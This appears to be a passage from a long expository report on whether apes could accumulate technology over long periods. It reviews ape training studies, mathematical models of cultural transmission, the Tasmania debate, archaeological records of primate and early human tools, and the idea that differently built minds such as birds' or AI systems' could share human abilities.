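*Pan the Tool-Maker* (Toth, Schick and colleagues, 1993) describes how Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to knock sharp flakes off a stone after watching a person do it. He used the flakes to cut a cord that held a box of food shut. He also found his own way to make them, by throwing one stone against a hard surface. He never became as skilled as the earliest known human toolmakers, although a bonobo's hands may explain part of the difference.

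Untrained apes do much worse. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021), Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues gave 11 chimpanzees the materials to make flakes and a reason to want them. None made a flake or used the ready-made ones the experimenters provided.

The contrast suggests that a bonobo has the abilities needed for flaking, but that apes are unlikely to start on their own. Kanzi had a demonstrator, a human upbringing and years of puzzles, so the contrast does not show which of these made the difference. He was also only one animal, and of a different species. Still, his own technique matters because it shows that he did more than repeat the demonstration. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that early human ancestors could each have invented flaking for themselves. If so, they would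 discover things on their own that living apes do not, before they needed to be better at copying.

### Reasoning, pretence and calls

Recent experiments have found abilities in apes that earlier ones did not. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one container and then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger and kept to it when the new evidence was weaker, which an animal that only followed the latest clue would not have done. They also took account of signs that earlier evidence had been misleading.

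Kanzi was also tested on pretence. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have had juice in it in about two-thirds of the trials, compared with the half expected from guessing. He usually chose real juice over pretend juice, so he had not simply mistaken the empty cup for a full one. Planning a kiln also requires keeping track of something that is not there, but imagining bricks that will be made next summer is much harder than imagining juice for a few seconds.

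Some apes combine calls without any teaching. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo communication system*, analysed recordings of wild bonobos and found two-call combinations whose meaning depends on the meanings of their parts. In some, one call modifies the meaning of the other instead of merely adding to it. Nobody has shown that bonobos can build longer combinations by the same rule.

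The training results suggest that apes have a weak ability to learn symbols and relations, rather than none. Taught apes do more than untaught ones, and they sometimes succeed with sentences, pairs or materials they have not met before. The case for a difference in kind between apes and humans is stronger for numbers and sentences, where one rule has to generate an unlimited series. Apes taught for years learned more items but not the rule. Limited memory could also explain this, if it kept them from noticing the rule.

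### What captivity cannot show

Teaching experiments can show that at least one ape can do something with help, but a failure doesn't rule out the ability in other apes. In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) warn against treating results from traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. Many captive apes lost their mothers early, and some came from medical laboratories or the entertainment industry. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports clear differences in cooperation and shared attention even between two groups of chimpanzees raised by people in nurseries.

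Captivity can also improve performance. Kalan and Tennie note that some captive apes use tools more than wild ones do, and that training apes to imitate changed the structure of their brains. Captive apes are therefore a poor guide to why wild chimpanzees have no technology. But the most heavily trained apes are the best evidence of what chimpanzees could do with every advantage.

Symbol-trained apes had human teachers. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, there is little evidence that apes explicitly teach one another. Van Leeuwen's trained females passed on a skill without teaching it, but only for the two months that the sessions lasted. Nobody knows whether a population of symbol-trained apes would keep or add to its symbols after the people left, and following one for ten generations would take about 250 years.

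## When more time leads to more technology

Nobody has followed a population of apes for ten generations, but mathematical models can simulate thousands. Models can't predict what chimpanzees would do, because researchers lack most of the measurements needed. They can still help researchers work out which differences between two populations would matter after a very long time if their genes stayed the same, and which would hardly matter.

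### How long a skill lasts

Suppose that one animal learns a skill from another, a third learns it from the second, and so on, and that each step succeeds with probability p. Counting the step that fails, the average number of steps that the skill lasts is:

1/(1 − p)

A skill passed down a single line of learners lasts an average of 10 steps at a copying fidelity of 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles the life of the skill. Even so, a single line is a poor way to preserve a skill for a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, or 40,000 generations, fidelity would have to be about 99.998%.

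A group preserves skills much better because several animals can have the same skill. If five youngsters watch a skilled adult and each has a 50% chance of learning, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Suppose that each youngster watches k random adults and learns from each skilled one with probability p. While the skill is rare, the number of animals that have it multiplies by about kp each generation, so the skill spreads if kp is more than 1 and dies out if kp is less than 1. If each youngster watches only one adult, k is 1, and any skill that is copied imperfectly eventually disappears unless some animal rediscovers it. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) is named after this result. Young chimpanzees learn termite fishing mainly from their mothers and maternal relatives, so k is probably small for them.

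### When gains outrun losses

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that could also improve their skills. Each group started with two of ten basic skills and went through 5,000 events. In each event, it gained a basic skill, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one. They varied the probabilities of these four events, which always added up to 1. They used a lower probability of loss to represent more faithful copying, because accurately copied skills disappear less often.

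Culture did not accumulate when losses made up more than half of the events. It accumulated a little when losses made up exactly half, and far more when they made up 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how cumulative the cultures were, while the rate of basic invention explained almost none.

The threshold is at one half partly because a group that loses skills more often than it gains them must end up with few. The kind of gain also matters, as two sets of runs with the same 40% loss rate show. In one, 30% of events were basic inventions, 10% were combinations and 20% were modifications, and the number of skills levelled off below 80. In the other, 10% were basic inventions, 20% were combinations and 30% were modifications, and the number grew exponentially. The likely reason is that there are only ten basic skills to invent. Once a group has them all,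 it can gain more only by combining and modifying. Those made up 30% of events in the first set, fewer than the losses, and 50% in the second, more than the losses.

So a group also has to build on the skills it already has. Lewis and Laland gave every group some ability to combine and modify skills, because they wanted to study small changes rather than major evolutionary ones. Their simulation supports the claim that better copying would be enough for a species that already improves its skills, but it doesn't show whether chimpanzees do.

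A simpler model, with made-up numbers, separates the two effects. A group has n skills. In each generation it gains *a* skills that somebody invents from nothing and bn skills that build on existing ones, and it loses mn. The number in the next generation is therefore:

n + a + bn − mn

If b is less than m, the number levels off at a/(m − b), where gains and losses balance. If b is greater than m, it grows without limit. The table shows three groups that start with no skills, with a = 2 and m = 0.10.

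| b | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 skills | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.09 | 19 skills | 127 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.11 | 21 skills | 341 | 4.2 million | None |

These groups differ only in degree, and an observer would hardly notice the difference after 250 years. Over a million years, however, the first two groups would spend nearly all of the time at their limits, while the third group's technology would keep growing. Better copying can have the same effect as more improvement. If the second group reduced its copying losses from 0.10 to 0.08, it would have no limit either.

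But if the animals cannot build on their skills at all, b is zero and the group levels off at 20. Cutting losses to a tenth raises that level to 200. Even with perfect copying, the group could collect only its latent solutions, which would eventually run out. Improvements can run out too. For the imaginary species that plans no more than three steps, b would fall towards zero as the species found the useful procedures.

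### How many learners a skill needs

The size of the population matters as well. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled N learners who all try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here z̄ is the average skill and Δz̄ is the change in it. The typical learner falls short of the person they copy by α, and β measures how much the learners' results vary. ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The constant ε, about 0.577, comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich used to model the results. Imperfect copying lowers the average skill, but a larger population is more likely to contain somebody who does unusually well, and the next generation copies that person.

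Skill neither rises nor falls when the number of learners is:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

This critical population is about 227 if α is six times β, 616 if it is seven times, and 1,674 if it is eight times. A slightly harder skill can therefore need nearly three times as many learners.

As with the violin, copying errors can help in this model. A larger α makes decline more likely, but a larger β gives learners more variety to choose from, which makes progress more likely.

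### The dispute about Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and estimated that there were 800 to 1,000 learners. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished, although stone tools gradually became finer.

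In Henrich's explanation, isolation left Tasmania with too few learners to sustain hard skills but enough to sustain easy ones. With 800 learners, a skill improves if its α is seven times β and declines if its α is eight times β. Everyone in the model has the same mental abilities, so a population can lose technology over time, as well as gain it, without any change in those abilities. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies further from the equator. People there ate similar foods, but they kept in touch with larger groups to the north and had bows, nets and sewn canoes.

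Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), answered that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks. He thinks people are more likely to lose skills because they change how they get food, or change their other tools, than because they have too few experts. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, add that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians certainly stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. That is easier than weaving a basket or building a bark canoe, and the Tasmanians kept doing both. If they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, that is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich suggests they had used some bone tools to make warm clothing, so a harder skill may have disappeared too, but the evidence is indirect.

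Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everybody copies the best person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn largely from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people start with their parents and then turn to somebody more successful. According to Henrich's equations, a mixture of the two slows change but leaves the critical population, N*, the same. This assumes children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as other learners, roughly N* people still have to copy the best, so a population in which only half do so must be about twice as large. There is still a threshold in that case, although it may be higher than Henrich calculated.

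Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and six of them found no effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because there are few records of who learned from whom. Researchers also disagree about what counts as complex technology. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, point out that an automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is easier to use.

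*Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding societies, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Laboratory studies that Derex and colleagues review also found more accumulation in larger or partly connected groups. Population size probably matters, but the evidence is weakest for hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closest to that of apes.

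### When there is too much to learn

In Henrich's model, a population above the critical size gains the same amount of skill in every generation for ever. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, changed this by making the loss in copying grow with the amount of skill. A longer recipe offers more chances to go wrong. The equation becomes:

Δz̄ = −αz̄ + β(ε + ln N)

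Skill now stops rising when it reaches β(ε + ln N)/α. In Mesoudi's example, with N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 1.3. Doubling the population raises the limit by only 13%, while halving α doubles it.

In a second model, each individual has a fixed budget of effort for learning and inventing. If the budget is 1,000 units and each skill takes 5 units to copy, nobody can learn more than 200 skills, and anyone who learns that many has no effort left to invent another. In one set of runs, adding people made little difference once the population reached about 100.

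Mesoudi sees signs that scientific knowledge is taking more effort to acquire. British students taking a master's degree in mathematics learn nothing discovered after about 1900. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Specialisation eases the problem, as it did in film-making. Some inventions also make learning easier, as printing did. When growing knowledge reduced the effort of copying and inventing in Mesoudi's model, knowledge accumulated slowly at first and then very fast, until the effort could fall no further.

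### What would have to change for apes

Chimpanzees could be close to a threshold without showing any sign of it, but there is no good way to tell. In 2012, Lewis and Laland knew of no estimates of typical copying fidelity for any species. The values of α, β and b for apes are just as uncertain.

Culture can change the size of a population, most directly through techniques that bring in more food. More food supports more animals, and a larger population can maintain more techniques. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes that models usually leave out this feedback, even though innovations such as farming change population size. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* includes the feedback, as well as contact between groups, which lets groups combine their inventions.

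But a larger population can make up for only so much poor copying, because Henrich's formula uses the logarithm of N. A hundred chimpanzees that learned from one another could maintain skills with α up to about 5.2 times β. If 200,000 chimpanzees could all learn from the same expert, the limit would be 12.8 times β. Making the population 2,000 times larger therefore raises the limit only about 2.5 times.

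Culture could also reduce losses. Van Leeuwen's chimpanzees tended to learn sooner if they had seen more successes, so a custom of letting the young watch for longer should help. Humans have reduced losses much further through deliberate teaching, speech and writing, but these customs depend on minds that can use them.

Learning by watching may be hard to evolve in the first place, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, when social learning was already common, it evolved along with large brains under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When the animals started out learning on their own, fidelity had to be nearly 100%. Because genes change in these simulations, the results apply to how human ancestors crossed the threshold, not to what culture alone could do for living apes.

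Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, propose a way for culture to accumulate without better copying. When a community grows and splits, each half keeps roughly the same mixture of habits. If a community has habits that work well together, such as finding large carcasses, guarding them and breaking the bones for marrow, it will grow and split more often, and the combination will spread. Andersson and Czárán's simulation produced this kind of accumulation. They argue that chimpanzees and bonobos still pass on habits in this way, but that only human ancestors had large carcasses to exploit, which rewarded more elaborate combinations. If so, different surroundings might have started accumulation in apes with no change in their minds. The result would have been a more complicated way of life made up of simple techniques, without technology nearly as advanced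 as a kiln.

Culture has the least control over b, the rate at which animals build on what they have. A richer culture leaves more objects and habits to combine, but some animal still has to combine them. If no ape can do this, b stays at zero, and larger populations and better copying only raise the level at which technology stops. If apes can do it occasionally, and b is only slightly below m, a few better customs could remove the limit without genetic change.

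## What long periods produced among apes, monkeys and early humans

Excavated tools show what happened to some technologies over periods far longer than any experiment. The finds from apes and monkeys go back a few thousand years, far less than the million years in the argument. Those from early humans go back more than three million years, but early humans also changed genetically over that time.

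### Nut cracking 4,300 years ago

Chimpanzees in Taï National Park, in Côte d'Ivoire, crack nuts by placing them on a hard surface and hitting them with a heavy stone or piece of wood. *4,300-Year-old chimpanzee sites and the origins of percussive stone technology* (Mercader, Barton and colleagues, 2007) reports that chimpanzees in the same forest were using stones 4,300 years ago. According to Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age*, the researchers found more than 200 stones at three sites and dated them using burned wood in the soil.

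The team first had to show that these were tools and not broken rocks. Mercader and two co-authors examined 90 stones without knowing where each came from. Some were from the African sites, some from a human site in Canada, and some from a part of the Rocky Mountains where only geological forces had shaped them. In almost all cases, the three identified only the stones from the African sites and the human site as deliberately modified.

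The researchers then had to rule out human users. People had probably struck flakes off 28 of the stones. The rest had the same pits and edge damage as the stones that chimpanzees use nearby today, and the large hammers also resembled those the chimpanzees use. Starch on 31 stones came mostly from nuts that chimpanzees eat and people there typically don't. The sites also contained none of the grinding tools that human foragers and farmers favoured.

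Chimpanzees seem to have cracked nuts in much the same way for some 170 generations, as we would expect if their technology had levelled off. But nut cracking is a single technique, and it may have stayed the same because it already worked well. People still hit nails with hammers, even though much of their other technology has changed.

Researchers also disagree about how old nut cracking is. Mercader suspects that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already pounded with stones, while the archaeologist John Shea thinks chimpanzees probably invented nut cracking themselves. The distribution of the habit supports Shea's view. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that some populations west of the Sassandra river, in Côte d'Ivoire, crack nuts, but none to the east do, even where nuts and stones are plentiful. If the common ancestor cracked nuts, many chimpanzee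 populations must have lost the skill. It is simpler to suppose that nut cracking was a rare invention that spread until it reached the river. This also fits the results of an experiment in Guinea, where chimpanzees did not invent nut cracking when they were given the materials.

### Capuchin tools that changed

Monkeys provide the clearest case of change. *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use* (Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues, 2019) describes 122 stone tools from four periods, excavated at a site in north-eastern Brazil where bearded capuchins still pound cashew nuts.

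| Years ago | Tools | Likely food |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 to 2,400 | Small, light hammers with heavy damage | Small foods that are easy to open, such as seeds |
| About 640 to 565 | Intermediate in size, with similar damage | Mostly small foods |
| About 257 to 27 | The largest hammers, with many large anvils | Some foods harder than cashews |
| Recent | Medium-sized hammers stained with cashew | Cashew nuts |

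The oldest hammers are probably so battered because small seeds did little to keep them from striking the anvil. Falótico and colleagues don't know why the tools changed. Different groups with different habits may have used the site, one group may have changed its habits, or cashew trees may not always have grown there.

The capuchins' stone tools changed without becoming more advanced. They got larger and then smaller again, apparently to suit the food, and after about 450 generations the capuchins were still pounding food with stones. The record also has long gaps, including one of about 1,800 years, so we can't tell whether the site preserves a single tradition.

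Some animal traditions improve with time. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. At first the sheep did not migrate. Over decades, successive generations travelled further and got better at reaching high pastures when the grazing was good. As in the wheel experiment, each generation can improve on the last only until it reaches the best possible result, which for the sheep is arriving at the best pastures at the best time.

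### Tool sets and old migrations

Most chimpanzee tools are sticks and leaves, which rot. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the history of these tools in genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities, covering all four subspecies.

Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* describes two kinds of genetic evidence of past contact between chimpanzee populations. Two chimpanzees with a recent common ancestor share long stretches of DNA, which break into shorter pieces over the generations. The length of these pieces therefore roughly shows when two populations were in contact, going back about 5,000 years. Genetic variants found in certain groups but rare elsewhere reveal older links, from up to 15,000 years ago.

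The researchers then compared these links with 15 foraging behaviours. Some needed no tools, and some needed one, such as a leaf used as a sponge. The most complex needed a set of tools. For instance, some chimpanzees pound open a hive with one tool, break into its inner chamber with another, and swab up the honey with a third.

Populations that shared tool sets were more likely to have been in contact than populations that did not, but this was not true of the simplest behaviours. This makes sense if simple habits are easy to reinvent and tool sets are not. Suppose that half of all communities would invent a simple habit independently. A quarter of all pairs of communities would then share it without any contact. If only one community in 100 would invent a certain tool set, only one pair in 10,000 would share it by coincidence, so most of the pairs that share it must have got it some other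 way.

Females are the likely carriers, since they usually leave their community when they mature. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* reports that genetic links also connect sites that have a tool set with sites that have only a simpler version, usually one of its parts. The researchers infer that chimpanzees developed the tool sets by adding to the simpler tools or modifying them.

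Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have a few instances of cumulative culture, and that these arose because there was some contact between groups. They think chimpanzee culture remained at an early stage because this contact was limited. They propose that groups in the human lineage mixed more and came to depend on exchanging ideas. Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, also mentions chimpanzees' strict hierarchies and lack of speech.

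### What the genetic links cannot show

Migrating females carry genes as well as skills, and their descendants tend to live in similar places. So two related populations might share a tool set because they inherited similar tendencies or because they live near the same kind of termite. The environment clearly has some effect. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* cites an analysis of 144 communities in which chimpanzees in more variable environments had more diverse behaviour, including tool use.

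The DNA shows that females moved and had young, but not who learned from whom. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) reviews evidence that primates who join a new group learn from its residents, who know the area better. A newcomer may therefore adopt local habits instead of spreading her own.

The genetic markers can date contact between groups, but not the origin of their tools. If a community has a full tool set and its relatives have only one of the tools, the community may have added the others. Or all the communities may once have had the full set and some lost part of it, as Henrich thinks happened to the harder skills in Tasmania. The genetic links would look the same in both cases.

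Specialists still disagree about how to interpret the results. Scientific American quotes Thomas Morgan, who was not involved in the study, calling it the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. This fits his view that open-ended culture, rather than cumulative culture, is unique to humans. *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture* (Moore and Tennie, 2025) cites the same study but maintains that copying seems to play little role in ape tool use.

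Even if Gunasekaram and colleagues are right, thousands of years of contact produced sets of only a few tools. More contact probably would not have led much further. Bonobo groups mix more peacefully than chimpanzee groups, yet wild bonobos rarely use tools to get food. If chimpanzees avoid or attack strangers partly because of their genes, more time for cultural change would not be enough to bring their groups together.

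### Three million years of stone tools

The oldest known stone tools in the human lineage are sharp flakes made by striking one stone with another. Some archaeologists date the first to 3.3 million years ago, although the evidence is firmer from about 2.6 million. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the ages of known sites that flaking began about 3.9 million years ago, if the disputed early finds are included. It adds that before then, the first members of the human lineage probably used tools about as complex as those of chimpanzees.

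The Oldowan, the earliest widespread style of flaking, lasted a very long time. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill altogether. This counts against one version of Boyd's suggestion that early technology came and went in small pockets, though single groups may still have lost the skill. If individuals could invent flaking for themselves, as some researchers argue, it could have continued without an unbroken line of teachers and learners.

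Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated toolmaking was by counting the steps in each method. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), they compared the results with what is possible without cumulative culture. They used three sources for this baseline: the stone tools of living primates, stones flaked by people with no experience, and stones flaked at random.

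| Period | Steps | Compared with the baseline | Generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it | 60,000 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping and slightly above it | 48,000 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Mostly far above it | 24,000 |

The longest method grew from six steps to seven over the first 2.7 million years, then to 18 over the next 600,000. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors came to rely on cumulative culture around the start of that second period, in the Middle Pleistocene, and possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

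Better sampling alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Younger tools are easier to find, and finding more tools tends to raise the upper end of a range. But a larger sample should also turn up more very simple methods, and the lower end of the range rose from one step to five.

The inexperienced toolmakers are a useful comparison because they had modern brains but no tradition to draw on. Tools made with methods well beyond theirs suggest that the makers had learned from earlier generations. But somebody who worked stone alone for a lifetime might also get further than a beginner in an experiment.

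This is also better evidence of growing complexity than researchers used to have. Vaesen and Houkes point out that two studies often cited as evidence of this growth did not measure complexity. One counted important discoveries in academic fields, and the other showed that inventions such as the transistor built on earlier ones.

### A million years with little progress

The early toolmakers come closer than any living animal to testing the million-year argument. They had hands, lived in groups and made sharp tools, and the first of them had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. After a million years, their toolmaking methods were still no more complex than those of beginners or other primates. Their descendants did develop more complex methods, so an observer who concluded at that point that more time would not help would have been wrong.

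But the observer might have been right about the toolmakers themselves, since their descendants had different genes and eventually much larger brains. The toolmakers used simple tools for tens of thousands of generations, which is strong evidence that time and living in groups are not enough to produce advanced technology. It is weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because technology could also have failed to accumulate because the groups were small and scattered.

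The stones suggest that later toolmakers could handle plans with more levels. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* compares two ways of removing a flake. In the Oldowan method, the maker positions the stone, grips the hammer and strikes. In a method from the late Acheulean, a tradition known for its handaxes, the maker also prepares the place where the blow will land. This preparation has its own steps, so the method has six nested levels instead of four. Read would expect this kind of change as working memory grew. But people can also learn a nested method one part at a time from somebody who already knows it, and the finished flake doesn't show how its maker learned.

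Other work puts the beginning of cumulative culture at roughly the same time. Moore and Tennie trace the first signs of copying to late handaxes from about 800,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Its evidence includes stone points fixed to wooden shafts, which are hard to learn to make by watching alone. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia, in Israel, from which the makers also struck carefully planned flakes, and treats this technique as another sign of cumulative culture. Because these judgements rely largely on the same kinds of tools, they support one another less than they seem to.

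Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, ask what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs. They conclude that by at least 600,000 years ago people could explain things to one another, perhaps with gestures and words. They see the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as crucial for modern language. They acknowledge that archaeologists cannot easily judge how hard a technique was for someone who grew up with it.

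### Brains, contact and culture changed together

Several things changed before the rise in complexity, which makes its cause harder for archaeologists to identify. ASU News says that, between 3.4 and 2 million years ago, foraging with tools probably led to changes in brain size and lifespan that prepared the way for cumulative culture. By the Middle Pleistocene, people controlled fire, kept hearths and built structures from logs.

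*Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* describes human populations in Africa that were sometimes isolated and sometimes in contact. They could adapt to local conditions while apart, then exchange genes and customs when they met. Contact could therefore improve a population's tools and alter its members' mental abilities at the same time.

Each explanation can fit this history. Larger brains may have let people invent longer methods, or longer methods may have favored larger brains. More contact may have caused both, or better food may have allowed larger populations with more contact. The order of events could help decide between these possibilities, but dates for finds this old are so uncertain that two changes 10,000 years apart would usually look simultaneous.

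The record of our own species is easier to interpret because anatomy changed less. *Homo sapiens* lived for some 11,500 generations before anyone farmed, and for much of that time their brains were at least as large as ours, which is a serious problem for a purely cognitive explanation.

A defender of that account can reply that the brain changed later in ways that skulls don't show. Colagè and d'Errico give dates for modern language that leave room for such a change, and they cite research finding that a rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was a real change in culture, not a result of better preservation. But even a change that recent would have come more than 30,000 years before farming. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico began farming independently, long after their ancestors had separated. It is much more likely that they already had the necessary abilities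 than that the same brain change happened separately in each place.

The long plateau among apes is a problem for a purely cultural account, but not for Boyd and Richerson, who think culture can accumulate only with a special psychological capacity. Together, the two problems suggest that the mind affects whether technology can keep growing, while history largely determines how advanced it is at any given time.

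### The tools that are missing

Reeves, Proffitt and colleagues (2024) note in *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* that most tools of living primates are made of wood, leaves or grass, which survive only in unusual conditions. Even stone tools can disappear from a site, because chimpanzees carry good hammers away and use them elsewhere. At one site where researchers had seen chimpanzees using hammerstones, a later excavation found broken pieces but no recognisable hammers.

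Skilled users can also leave less damage on their tools. Luncz, Slania and colleagues (2024), in *Tool skill impacts the archaeological evidence across technological primates*, gave wild chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques the same kinds of stone and let them crack nuts of similar hardness. The macaques succeeded with 94% of the nuts they tried and the chimpanzees with 62%. Because the macaques rarely missed, damage covered 1.8% of the surface of their hammers, compared with 9% for the chimpanzees'. So if chimpanzees had become better at cracking nuts over 4,300 years, their tools might have become harder to find.

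Early humans may have made complicated things from wood, hide or fibre that have not survived, long before their stone tools became complicated. If so, culture began to accumulate earlier than Paige and Perreault's count suggests, and perhaps more gradually. Colagè and d'Errico cite research on living African foragers who have modern minds and rich cultures but leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour, partly because they move often.

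Missing tools matter less to the evidence for a long plateau among apes. Chimpanzees could have invented and later lost techniques that we have no record of, including some more complex than any they use today. But if their technology had kept growing until the present, we would see living chimpanzees using it.

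## Whether a differently built mind can do what humans do

Comparing chimpanzees with humans cannot settle whether a mind built differently from ours could have technology. Chimpanzee brains are so much like ours that the comparison provides almost no evidence about a mind that works on other principles.

A differently built mind can do at least some of what humans do. Crows, parrots and octopuses are partial examples, and AI systems are a better one. AI systems are built very differently from brains, but by late 2026 they do a good deal of the intellectual work that people do, including proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The dispute is over how much of this ability they owe to the people whose writing they learned from.

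### One ability on different machinery

*Multiple realisability* is the idea that different physical systems can have the same ability. For example, a computer program and a clerk with index cards can both alphabetise a list of names. The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He argued that if an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry although their brains differ physically and chemically, then hunger cannot be the same thing as one particular brain state.

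William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) that such arguments describe the mental state loosely and the brain in detail. Hunger in an octopus and hunger in a dog are alike only when described loosely, and their brains may be alike too when described just as loosely. Whether two machines have the same ability therefore depends on how finely we describe it. For factories, a loose description is enough. A brickworks that makes good bricks is a brickworks whatever its manager's thoughts are like, so the question here does not depend on whether a machine is conscious or understands things as people do.

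Speed is a more practical limit, because a system can be capable of something in principle and still be far too slow for it to matter. Yudkowsky's immortal human with an endless paper tape could simulate von Neumann by hand. But if simulating one second of von Neumann's thinking took 10¹⁵ steps, a person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years.

Multiple realisability also doesn't tell us which machines have an ability. A pocket calculator is built differently from a brain, and it can't sort names. Only examples can show that a particular design works.

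### Crows, parrots and octopuses

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Birds have no six-layered cortex like ours. The corresponding part of their brain, the *pallium*, consists largely of clusters of cells. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species and finds that neurons are packed far more densely in parrots and songbirds (which include crows) than in primates.

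| Animal | Weight of brain | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw (a parrot) | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque (a monkey) | 87 g | 1.7 billion |

Some of these birds solve problems that once seemed to require an ape. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows short pieces that fitted together and put food beyond the reach of any single piece. Four of the crows joined two pieces without training, and one later made tools from three and four. *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos* (2023) describes a task for captive birds modelled on the termite fishing of the Goualougo chimpanzees. To get a cashew from a box, a bird had to pierce a membrane with a short, pointed stick and then fish with a long, flexible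 one. Several learned to do it, and some carried both tools to the box together when they needed both.

Planning is harder to demonstrate. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported that ravens chose a tool they would need later, even 17 hours later, and did at least as well as apes in similar tests. Johan Lind replied in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) with a computer simulation in which a learner that only attached value to rewarded objects produced much the same results. The ravens may have planned, or they may have picked up an object that had brought them a reward before. The same doubt applies to many ape experiments, so it hardly affects the comparison between ravens and apes.

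A raven's pallium has about a sixth as many neurons as the cortex of the one chimpanzee in the earlier estimate. If ravens and chimpanzees are about equally good at these tasks, performance must depend on more than the number of neurons.

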